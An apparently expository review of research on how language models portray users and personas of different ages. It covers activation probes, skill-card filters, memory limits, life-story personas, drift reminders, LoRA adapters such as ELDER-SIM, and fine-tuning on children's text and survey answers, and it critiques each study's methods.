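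Models do form an internal estimate of someone's age. A researcher tested Llama-3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 600 conversations written by GPT-3.5 and labelled with the user's age group (child, adolescent, adult or older adult). The researcher trained a separate probe (a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity) for each age group at each of the model's 28 layers. Some probes identified the user's age group with about 95% accuracy.

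When a new user took over a conversation, the probes usually showed the estimate changing at once if the text announced the switch, and within about two exchanges if it didn't. When the researcher added the pattern for an age group to the model's activity, the answers seemed to suit that group better, although nobody rated them systematically.

But these probes estimate the age of the user, not of a character the model is playing. A model may recognise that a user is a child and still portray a child unconvincingly. Playing a child also requires withholding knowledge, making mistakes suited to the child's age and expressing a child's desires, and the experiment tested none of these abilities.

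The probes may also have learned clichés. A user who liked dinosaurs and candy activated the pattern for a child, and one who wanted ideas for retirement activated the pattern for an older adult. Much of the activation came from nouns like these. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations, a probe could score well by recognising the stereotypes of children in GPT-3.5's writing. The four age groups are too broad to show whether Llama distinguishes a 7-year-old from a 10-year-old, or a 66-year-old from an 86-year-old.

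Llama itself made poor use of the information. When the researcher asked it for the user's age group, it answered "child" for most conversations, whatever the true group. Strengthening the correct pattern improved its answers. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use reliably in its answers, much as Zhang's models could state a character's limits and then fail to follow them.

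### Which cause fits which failure

| Observed failure | Likely contributor | Does a shortage of text also explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Child personas get too many school questions right | Training for correct answers | Partly, because children's own writing would supply more typical mistakes |
| GPT-5.4 gets full marks for memory at every persona age | Memory without limits | Poorly, because these scores are not typical of adults either |
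| A 7-year-old agent asks for coffee | Adult setting | Yes, because adults often write about coffee when tired |
| Elderly agents rarely mention health or technology | Adult setting and a post-trained preference for pleasant lives | Partly, because general text rarely states an older author's age |
| Older personas become caricatures | Prompts that emphasise age | Yes, because younger people write much of the text about old age |
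| Personas of the same age are too alike | Post-training | Partly, because some groups have few recognisable examples |
| Base models' opinions fit people over 65 worst | None of these four causes | Yes, although random answering could also contribute |

The data explanation is strongest for opinions and stereotypes. Base models matched the answers of people over 65 least well on survey questions that did not involve a setting such as a job or coffee shop, or depend on long memory. The other causes also don't readily explain why an older character in a story needs a grandchild's help with an app.

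A shortage of children's own words is a weaker explanation when a persona fails to make a well-documented childhood mistake. The 2-year-old persona answered correctly about Maxi's chocolate even though the model could already describe the usual mistake, so more text about false beliefs would probably not have helped. The shortage is a more plausible cause of errors in ordinary conversation, because few books describe how a 7-year-old changes the subject or asks for help with a sore tummy.

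## Richer profiles and written limits on the agent

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions, the information available to it and the detail in a persona's description. The easiest option is to write rules for how the persona should talk. In the child-safety benchmark *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a model plays a child aged 7 to 11 under such rules. It should write one to three sentences per message in simple language, and it must not sound like "an adult, researcher, lawyer, policy expert, or red-teamer" (someone who attacks a system to find its faults).

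Rules like these may remove sentences that no child would say, but they don't change the model's underlying knowledge, and the same rules apply to a 7-year-old and an 11-year-old. More ambitious methods also try to limit an agent's memory and reasoning.

### Skill cards from children's speech and writing

With age prompting alone, GPT-5.4's results on the ChildAgentEval benchmark did not follow a sensible age order, so Shen and colleagues developed a method called skill-guided distillation. They began by collecting speech and writing by people aged 6 to 17, in four age bands. For children up to 11, they mainly used speech, including CHILDES transcripts and children's retellings of a picture book about a frog. For teenagers, they used classroom discussions, interviews and written stories. They removed all adult speech.

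Next, they measured the language in each band, including sentence length, grammatical depth, how concrete the words were and how often speakers corrected themselves. They also counted verbs about mental states (such as "think"), causal words (such as "because") and conditional clauses. They measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words in a short stretch of text by the length of that stretch, then averaging this ratio as the stretch moved through the text. This makes long and short texts comparable, because long texts repeat words such as "the" more often, which would lower a ratio taken over the whole text.

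GPT-5.4 then acted as a teacher model. Given the statistics and samples of the original text, it wrote a skill card for each band. The card set limits on vocabulary and on the number of reasoning steps, and described the strategies and mistakes to expect. Five filters applied the card to the agent:

| Filter | What it does |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Simplifies grammar and keeps younger personas from using academic concepts |
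| Working memory | Limits what the agent carries from one web page to the next, or adds noise to it |
| Reasoning | Restricts younger personas to matching what they see, and lets older ones test hypotheses |
| Visual judgement | Makes younger personas easy to mislead with height and area, like a child who thinks a taller glass must hold more |
| Social perspective | Has young children explain rules from their own point of view, and lets teenagers refer to institutions |

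This material is a better guide to vocabulary than to the other abilities. For example, a child's story about a frog doesn't show how many digits that child could repeat. Shen and colleagues also used summaries of child development, and GPT-5.4 may have added other assumptions about what children can do. The measurements also mix age with medium, because people usually write longer sentences than they speak.

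### What the filters changed

The vocabulary subtest shows the clearest effect. These are GPT-5.4's shares of the available marks:

| Age with age prompting | Score | Age band with skill card | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.93 | 6–8 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 9–11 | 0.49 |
| 13 | 0.71 | 12–14 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 15–17 | 0.81 |

On the harder words, a complete and suitably abstract definition earns two points, and a partly correct or overly concrete one earns one. If the word were "island", "land with water all around it" might earn two points and "where we went on the boat" one. A filter that turned every two-point answer into a one-point answer would halve the score, which is roughly what happened to the youngest persona. This is only a likely explanation, because Shen and colleagues did not test the five filters separately.

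The total scores, again as shares of the available marks, were:

| Model | Age prompting (7, 10, 13, 16) | Skill cards (youngest to oldest band) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53, 0.49, 0.46, 0.52 | 0.41, 0.42, 0.49, 0.50 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.37, 0.48, 0.44, 0.39 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.46, 0.47, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.31, 0.31, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.33, 0.37 |
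| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 0.32, 0.34, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.24, 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 0.28, 0.29, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.27 |

Shen and colleagues summarised the order with a rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of ages and d is the difference between a persona's rank by age and its rank by score. With age prompting, GPT-5.4's scores ranked 4th, 2nd, 1st and 3rd from the bottom, so Σd² is 14 and ρ is −0.40. With the cards, the two rankings were identical, so ρ was 1.00.

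A correlation of 1.00 means only that the scores were in the right order, so the step from 0.41 to 0.42 counts as much as the step from 0.42 to 0.49. Four scores would fall into the right order by chance once in 24 times, although chance is unlikely to explain similar results in all four proprietary models.

According to Shen and colleagues, the two open-weight models do not show clear age ordering. Their rounded scores never fall from one age band to the next, but rise by only 0.05 and 0.04 in total, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 for the proprietary models. Qwen3.5-27B scored below 10% on vocabulary at every age, with or without the cards, so a vocabulary filter could do little to lower its score.

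The memory filter affected the models very unevenly. GPT-5.4 still repeated every digit sequence correctly in all four age bands, presumably because it still had access to the digits. Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on the same task rose with age from 0.47 to 1.00, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.53 to 1.00.

The card lowered the IQ of GPT-5.4's youngest persona from 131 to 121, which is still 1.40 standard deviations above the norm for its age. The persona's mix of abilities also remained very unlike a child's, with scores of 158 for verbal knowledge, 180 for working memory, 68 for visual reasoning and 71 for processing speed.

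### Lower scores or childlike thinking

Shen and colleagues argue that the younger personas were not just failing at random, because their language was also simpler. GPT-5.4's score on a scale of language complexity rose from 0.09 in the youngest band to 0.38 in the oldest. But the vocabulary filter tells young personas to use simple language, so this mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. Shen and colleagues conclude that current agents mostly "imitate child-like surface features while retaining adult-level cognitive structures".

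A stricter test is whether limited agents and children find the same questions hard. Balog and Bakken, who found that models prompted to play a Norwegian fifth-grader got nearly every reading question right, also tried limiting the model's memory. In one version, the model reads a text and writes down at most four facts. The program then deletes the text, and the model must answer every question from those facts. In the other version, the model sees the question first and writes down at most two facts that seem relevant.

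The limits of four and two came from psychological research on working memory, not from the pupils' scores. A question that depends on a missing fact forces the model to guess. The table compares the results with those of real pupils:

| Simulated pupils | Error in average score (percentage points) | Distance from real distribution | Correlation with real question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompt only | 28.7 | 0.732 | 0.255 |
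| GPT-5.4, four facts | 12.9 | 0.188 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5.4, two facts for each question | 27.1 | 0.618 | 0.397 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt only | 27.9 | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, four facts | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.301 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, two facts for each question | 23.8 | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Another group of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.895 |

With four facts, the pupils Llama simulated had nearly the right average score and a fairly realistic spread. But they were worse than random guessing for identifying which questions are hard. Noting two facts for each question helped more with identifying hard questions, but left the scores far too high.

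The realistic spread of scores is also less impressive than it looks, because every simulated pupil had the same memory limit and their scores differed through luck and the texts they were given. With about 30 questions per pupil, luck alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 8 percentage points. Real pupils also differ in reading ability, and a weak reader this week will probably still be one next week, whereas nothing in the simulation makes a low-scoring pupil score low again.

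Two control experiments help explain what the limit does. In one, Balog and Bakken randomly changed correct answers to wrong ones until the average matched that of real pupils. The correlation with question difficulty was then close to zero, so limiting memory does more than lower the score. In the other, the simulated pupils kept random facts instead of the most important ones and did about equally well overall, which suggests that the amount of information matters more than which facts the model keeps.

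A real 10-year-old may miss the point of a text, misremember it or remember an irrelevant detail. Balog and Bakken claim only that restricting information brings the results closer to children's, not that it reproduces these mistakes. They also scored each answer as right or wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether simulated pupils chose the same wrong answers as real ones.

### Life stories for adult personas

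A child persona usually needs to know less, whereas an older persona's description often lacks the detail to distinguish one 75-year-old from another. The usual remedy for older personas is therefore to add detail. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) gave personas whole life stories. They prompted a base model with open-ended questions such as "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 answers. Models trained to follow instructions had given short, vague answers.

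One narrator, in their sixties, grew up hungry in the backwoods. They recall their mother spending their whole allowance on red roses at 29 cents a stem. A story like this can suggest values and habits that a list of demographic facts would leave out.

A story may not mention the narrator's age or education, so Moon and colleagues had the model answer demographic questions as the narrator several times. They then matched stories to real survey respondents:

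match = P(same age group) × P(same sex) × P(same education) × …

If the model assigns a narrator the right age group 80% of the time, the right sex 90% and the right education 50%, the match on those three is the product of the rates, 0.36. The researchers picked a closely matching story for each respondent, added the respondent's actual demographic facts and asked the survey questions.

For one survey, on medicine and food, they broke down the results by age. The table shows how far Llama-3-70B's answers were from those of real people in each group, with 0 as a perfect match:

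| Age | Short biography | List of demographic questions and answers | Life story | One half of the real people against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.077 |
| 50–64 | 0.277 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.092 |
| 65+ | 0.318 | 0.329 | 0.303 | 0.102 |

Life stories gave the best match in every age group but helped the oldest least. Compared with a short biography, they reduced the error by 0.044 for people under 50 and by 0.015 for people over 65. The gap in error between the youngest and oldest groups was 0.074 with the biography, 0.100 with the list and 0.103 with life stories. A base model trained on little text by older people may also write less realistic stories about them, though Moon and colleagues did not test this.

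Even the general benefit depends on the model. With Mixtral-8x22B, the same kind of life story gave a worse match than a short biography on two of the study's three surveys.

*Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, extends the method by generating longer stories from the questions of a real interview project, the American Voices Project, then selecting stories to match a target population on characteristics such as age. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that many failures of simulated people come from telling an assistant to play a person instead of using a base model, which would be better suited. In Kang's work, longer and more coherent stories helped models reproduce how American political partisans see one another. This result is encouraging for simulating group identity in general, but it isn't evidence about age.

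### When more detail makes a persona worse

Asking a model to fill in a persona's details can also introduce errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with personas that had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. Models then added facts such as occupation and income, followed by opinions and habits. In another version, the models wrote free descriptions. Six open models produced about a million personas in total.

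The more detail the models wrote into the personas, the further the simulated opinions tended to move from real ones. In a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election, which Donald Trump won, the personas with free-form descriptions voted Democratic in every state. Personas with more model-written detail also became more likely to prefer La La Land to Transformers, though there were no real answers to compare this with.

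The free descriptions were much more positive, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and contained little about hardship. A model asked to expand "a widow of 81" may therefore describe a proud grandmother with a busy social life, and seldom a lonely woman who hates her hearing aid. This is an inference, since the study concerns politics and general opinions rather than old age.

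Interviews avoid invented details because the information comes from the person. The best-known example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). According to Ahn and colleagues, it built agents from what about 1,000 people said about themselves, including in two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, an agent would match 68% of them. The study compares the best- and worst-predicted groups by political ideology, race and gender, so that comparison doesn't show whether interviews help older personas in particular.

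A high score of this kind can also hide how little an agent knows about a particular person. Suppose people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, and a retired nurse rates it at 90. In August 2026, Ahn and colleagues separated these two parts:

person's answer = average answer to the question + person's deviation from it

The nurse's deviation is +30. A model that predicts 60 for everyone will often be fairly close without using any information about her. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average human answer to each question was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

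They then measured how much of the variation in people's deviations the model could predict. In the data from Peng and colleagues' digital twins, GPT-4.1 predicted 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. Even the full record left more than 95% of the variation unexplained.

People's inconsistency can't explain this. In a related dataset where the same people answered questions twice, 61.2% of the variation was stable, and the model predicted only 5.28%. The profiles also contained more useful information than the model extracted. A simple statistical method using the same records as the digital twins predicted 9.00%, although it also learned from other people's answers to each question, which gave it an advantage.

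These results concern individuals rather than age groups, so they are only suggestive about age fidelity. A simulated group of 75-year-olds could have the right average and spread even if the model couldn't predict which of them likes jazz. Individual accuracy matters more when the persona represents a particular person, such as a digital twin of a care-home resident. A longer profile may make that twin sound more like the resident without making its predictions much better.

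### Reminders in long conversations

A persona that starts well can still fade during a conversation, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found with simulated students who had attention deficit disorder. Several of the same researchers tested remedies in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026). They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, in which one of four models played such a student talking to a friend about school.

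Every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In some conversations, the program then sent the student a short reminder to stay in character or repeated the whole persona description, either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far from its first value. In another version, a separate model identified which symptoms had faded and wrote a specific instruction for the student's next reply.

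| Correction | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover the period after the second rating, when the corrections could start to work. In that period, the score fell by about 2.39 points per rating without corrections and by 0.32 with specific instructions, which is an 87% smaller decline. Waiting for drift before correcting it had no clear overall advantage over correcting on a fixed schedule, so a developer who only wants to repeat the persona description doesn't need to monitor the conversation.

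The 87% probably overstates how much better the specific instructions made the portrayal. The model that wrote them saw the scores on the same 18 questions the researchers used to measure success, so it may have taught the student to do well on that questionnaire. It also had information that the simpler reminders didn't provide.

Leins and colleagues warn that stable behaviour is not necessarily valid. Their method pulls the student back towards its behaviour at the start of the conversation, whether or not that behaviour was realistic. An age persona would need a different target, such as the average sentence length of real 5-year-olds. Otherwise, if a 5-year-old persona sounded 12 at the start, the method would keep it sounding 12.

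Some of the fading may be realistic, because a student who has already complained about losing her homework may move on to another subject. The study didn't include conversations with real students for comparison, so it can't show how much the score should fall.

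## Adapters and age-targeted fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This changes the model's weights, which prompts, filters and life stories do not. Chu and colleagues proposed age-targeted fine-tuning and persona-specific adapters but tested neither. One group has since built an adapter for elderly agents, and others have trained models on children's reading material, pupils' mistakes and survey answers.

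### How an adapter works

Fine-tuning uses the same basic step as pretraining. The training program gives the model part of an example, such as the start of a sentence by a real 7-year-old, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to the child's next word. If training adjusts every weight, each age group needs its own copy of the whole model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed training a small correction instead. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, large tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, replaces such a matrix W with

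W + (α/r)BA

B is a tall matrix with only r columns, A is a wide matrix with only r rows, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training changes A and B but leaves W fixed. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and height. With r = 16, the count is:

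- W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, all fixed
- A and B: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, all trained

The adapter therefore trains less than 1% as many weights as the matrix contains, but it can make only a limited kind of change. A takes 16 measurements of its input, and B turns each measurement into one fixed adjustment. In a very simplified picture, one measurement might detect a tired speaker choosing a drink, and its adjustment might favour juice over coffee. Hu and colleagues found that even r = 1 or 2 was enough to adapt GPT-3 to tasks such as summarising conversations and writing database queries, but portraying a seven-year-old may require more adjustments.

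Adapters take up little storage. Hu and colleagues estimate that 100 fully tuned copies of GPT-3 would need about 35 terabytes, while one copy with 100 adapters would need about 354 gigabytes. A developer could keep an adapter for ages 6 to 8, another for 9 to 11 and so on up to the over-85s, and load the right one for each agent. Simulating a family would be slightly awkward, because once an adapter has been merged into the weights, the model can't easily process a grandmother and her grandson in the same batch. Keeping the adapters separate solves this but makes the model a little slower.

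One adapter could instead serve all ages, with the age stated in the prompt, so that the model could use what it learns about 74-year-olds when playing someone of 76. Several adapters could also be mixed, a technique that *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews for other tasks. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) gave each user a separate adapter, trained on that person's messages in role-playing chats. In a small test with two users, judges had to tell the real person's message from the simulated one. The chosen adapters fooled one judge 46.7% of the time and another 55.1%, where 50% means that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Tuning the whole model did better, but it takes much more computation and risks memorising a person's examples when there are fewer than 1,000.

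### ELDER-SIM

In *Elder-Sim*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present the most developed attempt at an adapter for old age. They wanted "digital twins" of elderly patients for rehearsing care and trying out interventions, and worried that a simulated patient's personality would drift between sessions. Their platform, ELDER-SIM, also has agents that play nurses, doctors, relatives and neighbours.

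Each agent has a profile with its age, health, family situation and scores from 1 to 5 on five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Wang and colleagues then added three components, one at a time.

The first was memory. A short-term store holds up to 100 turns of conversation, along with the agent's current emotions. A database keeps events, facts, changes of belief and summaries of earlier sessions. One sample entry records a hospital stay with pneumonia in 2021, marked as frightening and important.

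The second was a belief module, taken from cognitive behavioural therapy. It links a person's history to a core belief ("I am helpless"), a rule that follows from it ("If I ask for help, people will reject me") and a habit such as avoidance. When, for instance, a daughter criticises how her father takes his pills, the module uses these beliefs to produce a quick thought, an emotion and then a reaction.

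The third was a LoRA adapter with r = 16. Wang and colleagues trained it on 19,717 instruction-answer pairs derived from the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study and rewritten as conversation from an older adult's point of view.

To compare the four versions, they put six agents through ten scenes, such as refusing medicine, grieving for a spouse or struggling with a digital health tool. Each agent went through each scene five times, for 300 responses per version. A rubric then scored the personality shown in each response. These are the results:

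| Version | Internal consistency | Test–retest reliability | Role discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3% |
| With memory | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9% |
| With memory and beliefs | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4% |
| With memory, beliefs and adapter | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2% |

Internal consistency is high when an agent that seems more anxious than the others in one scene also seems more anxious than them in the rest. Test–retest reliability measures whether scores stay the same when the scenes are repeated, and role discrimination measures how often the agents can be told apart.

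The belief module improved internal consistency the most, adding 0.186, compared with 0.048 for the adapter and 0.004 for memory. Wang and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that remembering an event doesn't determine how a person will feel about it.

The adapter's contribution is hard to judge because the last step seems to have changed the underlying model as well as adding the adapter. Wang and colleagues trained the adapter on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but the platform's default model was the 14-billion-parameter version. An adapter made for one can't be loaded into the other because their matrices have different sizes. Running the 7-billion version with memory and beliefs but no adapter would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

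The statistics for this step are also inconsistent. The paper reports p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons, but its t value (2.87 with 4 degrees of freedom) implies a p value of about 0.045 before correction and 0.27 after it. The scores for the five separate traits would give a far larger t value. The four role-discrimination percentages match 30, 32, 34 and 35 correct answers out of 36. If there were 36 judgements, the adapter added one correct answer.

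### What the adapter may have learned

Only three of the six agents were older adults, and the others were healthcare providers. Role discrimination is therefore a weak test of age fidelity, since a model can distinguish a geriatrician from a lonely widower without portraying either well.

It also complicates internal consistency, which for k scenes is roughly

consistency = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

where c is the average correlation between scenes. If the ten scenes were the items, c rose from 0.19 with the prompt alone to 0.45 with beliefs and 0.61 with the adapter. Because these correlations compare the agents with one another, a model can raise them by making every nurse more organised and every widower more anxious. Caricature improves the score.

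The highest score is not the most realistic one either, since a retired teacher may dread hospital but be relaxed about money. Nobody put the ten scenes to real older people, which would be necessary to know whether c should be 0.2 or 0.6. In their limitations section, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the agents match "real older adults' longitudinal behaviors, clinician assessments, or clinical outcomes". They add that they had no blinded human raters, used one family of models and relied on Chinese data, which may not carry over to other countries.

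The example profile in ELDER-SIM describes a 72-year-old retired teacher, a widower with high blood pressure and diabetes, and tells the model to speak "slowly and deliberately", show traditional values and express distrust of modern technology. Chu and colleagues found health, technology and tradition missing from their elderly agents. ELDER-SIM's designers write these themes into the profile, so their appearance in a conversation would not show what the adapter had learned from the survey. The platform's typical older adult is also low in extraversion and high in neuroticism. Some older people are like that, and a care trainer may want to practise with such a patient, but these traits are a poor default for old age.

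It's also unclear how much of older people's own language reached the adapter. A survey mostly records ratings and chosen options, so the conversational wording must have come largely from the conversion. Judging by the training figures, the pairs were probably very formulaic. The final loss was about 0.05, which, if measured in the usual way, means the model gave the next piece of text an average probability of about 95%. Ordinary talk is much less predictable than that, and the model could hardly have memorised the pairs, because 2,000 steps of eight examples covered only 16,000 of the 19,717 pairs, each seen at most once. The survey also includes people from the age of 45, so some of the "older adults" may have been middle-aged.

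ELDER-SIM speaks as an older person, which few fine-tuned models attempt. Wang and colleagues have shown that their agents stay consistent, and that a written theory of a character's beliefs helps more with this than fine-tuning does.

### Models that speak to an age group

Most models described as "for" children or older people are meant to talk to them. For KidLM, an early example, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) collected 286,000 documents, about 50 million words, from 21 sources such as children's news sites. Adults wrote most of this text for children, and children wrote some of it. Where the sites gave a grade level, the material went up to about sixth grade, or age 12.

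Nayeem and Rafiei used it to train RoBERTa, a small older model that fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. In one version, they hid 15% of very common words such as "the", 20% of words from a list of those young pupils reliably know, and 25% of all other words, to train the model more on the words that convey a text's subject.

The training changed the model's predictions. For "On my birthday, I want ___", the original RoBERTa's top prediction was "you", at 9.6%, while the new version's was "chocolate", at 52.7%. For "I am scared of ___", the top prediction changed from "death" to "spiders". The simpler of the two KidLM versions also predicted text for second-graders better than the original did. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose from, was 21.4, compared with 32.2 for the original.

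KidLM's answers were odder when the word "bloodshed" was hidden in a sentence saying that the presence of observers "hasn't stopped the bloodshed". It suggested "villagers", "goats" and "fun". Nayeem and Rafiei regard such answers as simpler and more suitable for children, though no children took part in the evaluation. The model never saw the hidden word, so missing its meaning was not an error, but a child who had watched the news might well have said "fighting". KidLM learned what adults choose to tell children, and a persona built on it would probably sound like a children's magazine.

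Shen and colleagues cite projects from 2025 that also try to suit models to young users. For older users, *GrandGuard* (2026) describes an adapter that recognises requests and replies that are risky in an elderly person's circumstances. Training it took 2,000 examples on that subject, 1,242 general ones and about two hours on a single graphics card. The adapter doesn't portray a persona, but it gives an idea of how little data and computing time this kind of training now needs.

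### Models that make pupils' mistakes

Fine-tuned student models speak as learners. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) lists more than a dozen projects that fine-tuned or prompted models to predict pupils' errors in mathematics, exams and programming. The fine-tuned models address a failing of child personas that prompting has not fixed, because they are trained on wrong answers, whereas ordinary post-training uses right ones.

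Real mistakes are scarce, so some researchers generate them. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas have a model propose misconceptions that could lead to a given wrong answer, then check whether each misconception leads back to that answer. For example, if a pupil says that 52 − 38 = 26, "takes the smaller digit from the larger" passes the check, but "forgot to borrow" might not. Training on the examples that passed made models better at giving the wrong answer a misconception produces and at inferring the misconception from the answer. The wrong options they wrote for multiple-choice tests also came closer to those that experts write.

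*PS²* (2026) trains its weakest simulated student without any real pupils' responses. The student learns from model-written solutions that contain either conceptual errors, which come from misunderstanding the problem, or procedural errors.

In a lesson, a simulated pupil needs to respond realistically to feedback as well as make the initial mistake. According to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), a faithful simulated pupil should switch to the right answer only if the teacher's feedback addresses the misconception. If the teacher just says "check your subtraction", the pupil above should stick to 26 or argue, but it may correct its answer when told that 2 − 8 needs a ten from the next column. This is a better standard than a profile that forbids all learning, and it is useful for an age adapter too.

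However, none of these models represents a particular age. Adults who return to school also make the mistake of always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. A simulated pupil could reproduce that mistake perfectly and still talk like an adult. To make an error model portray a 7-year-old, a developer would need to know which mistakes are common at seven and rare at ten, which requires real answers from both ages.

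### Training on survey answers

Surveys supply real answers with ages attached, at least for adults. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained LoRA adapters on 3,229 questions from American polls. For each question, the model saw a description of a group and learned to match the whole spread of that group's answers. The penalty was

loss = Σ p ln(p / q)

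where p is the share of people who chose an answer and q is the probability the model gave it. If 60% of a group says yes and the model says 90%, the loss is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. It falls to 0 only when the model also says 60%.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Llama-2-7B on only each group's most popular answer. On new questions, its distance from people's real answers was 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 without fine-tuning. Training it to match the full spread of answers reduced the distance to 0.106. An adapter trained on what "most 75-year-olds" say would probably flatten the group by repeating the majority view in every persona.

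Suh and colleagues described 22 groups to the model in training, by region, education, sex, race, income, politics and religion. None of the groups was defined by age. The trained model nevertheless came closer to every age group. Here a lower distance is better, and the last column shows how much of the avoidable error disappeared:

| Age | Before training | After training | Expected from sampling alone | Avoidable error removed |
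|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 | 55% |
| 30–49 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 0.014 | 42% |
| 50–64 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 38% |
| 65+ | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 44% |

General training on answering polls can cut the error for over-65s by 40%, so an age adapter that achieves the same reduction may have learned nothing about being over 65. People over 65 remained the worst-predicted age group.

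To test whether the model used the group descriptions, Suh and colleagues compared its predictions for each group with the real answers of the other groups. If the model ignored the descriptions, its predictions for young people would fit older people's answers just as well. They report that the trained model's pattern of differences between groups, including age groups, resembled the pattern among real people, while the untrained model's did not. The model got better at using age labels despite never having been trained on them, perhaps because it learned to give more weight to group descriptions in general.

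Suh and colleagues' model predicts percentages for groups. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer as individuals. Their data contain 2.9 million responses from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments, with profiles that usually state an exact age. On 40 experiments left out of training, fine-tuning reduced the distance between Qwen2.5-14B's answers and people's from 0.205 to 0.151. Chance differences between samples would give a distance of 0.125. Before fine-tuning, the model did slightly worse than if it had spread its answers evenly over the scale (0.203).

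Yet its accuracy for individuals fell too, from 72.9% to 69.5%. Making a model's answers vary more realistically can make it worse at predicting individuals. If the answers of 75-year-olds form a bell curve, a model that always gives the average will be off by 0.80 standard deviations on a typical answer, while one that varies exactly as people do will be off by 1.13, because its variation and theirs don't coincide. Developers therefore have to decide whether they want a realistic spread of answers across a group or the best guess about one person. A second training method, which rewarded the model for preferring a person's own answer to someone else's in the same experiment, raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but left the distance at 0.181.

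Kolluri and colleagues also broke down the results of the smaller Llama3-8B by demographic group. Training reduced the error by an average of 28.5% but narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups by only 10.6%, so the gap grew relative to the remaining error. Fine-tuning on data from all groups improves predictions for each of them, but it doesn't by itself even out the differences.

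More recent studies try to combine such predictions with real interviews. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) fine-tunes on two large American surveys, one of them about health. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) includes a version that needs only a few real answers to each new question. This approach could suit people over 85, since most surveys reach few of them.

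A model trained on multiple-choice answers may still talk like an assistant. Kolluri and colleagues did not test open questions, so their work does not show whether an agent with such an adapter would talk like an older person in conversation, for example by mentioning a hip problem over lunch. Model size may also matter. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained fourteen models on people's choices in psychology experiments, with adapters from r = 4 to r = 64. Larger models were not much better at predicting experiments like those in training, but they were better at predicting unfamiliar ones. A small model with an age adapter could therefore do well on a survey but poorly in a simulated town.

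### Obstacles in the data

**Consent and privacy.** The best training data for an adapter that portrays a 7-year-old would be thousands of hours of 7-year-olds' everyday speech. Parents who agree to recordings for language research may not agree to their use in a product that imitates their child. Models can also repeat parts of their training text, and a single story about a divorce in a small collection could identify a family.

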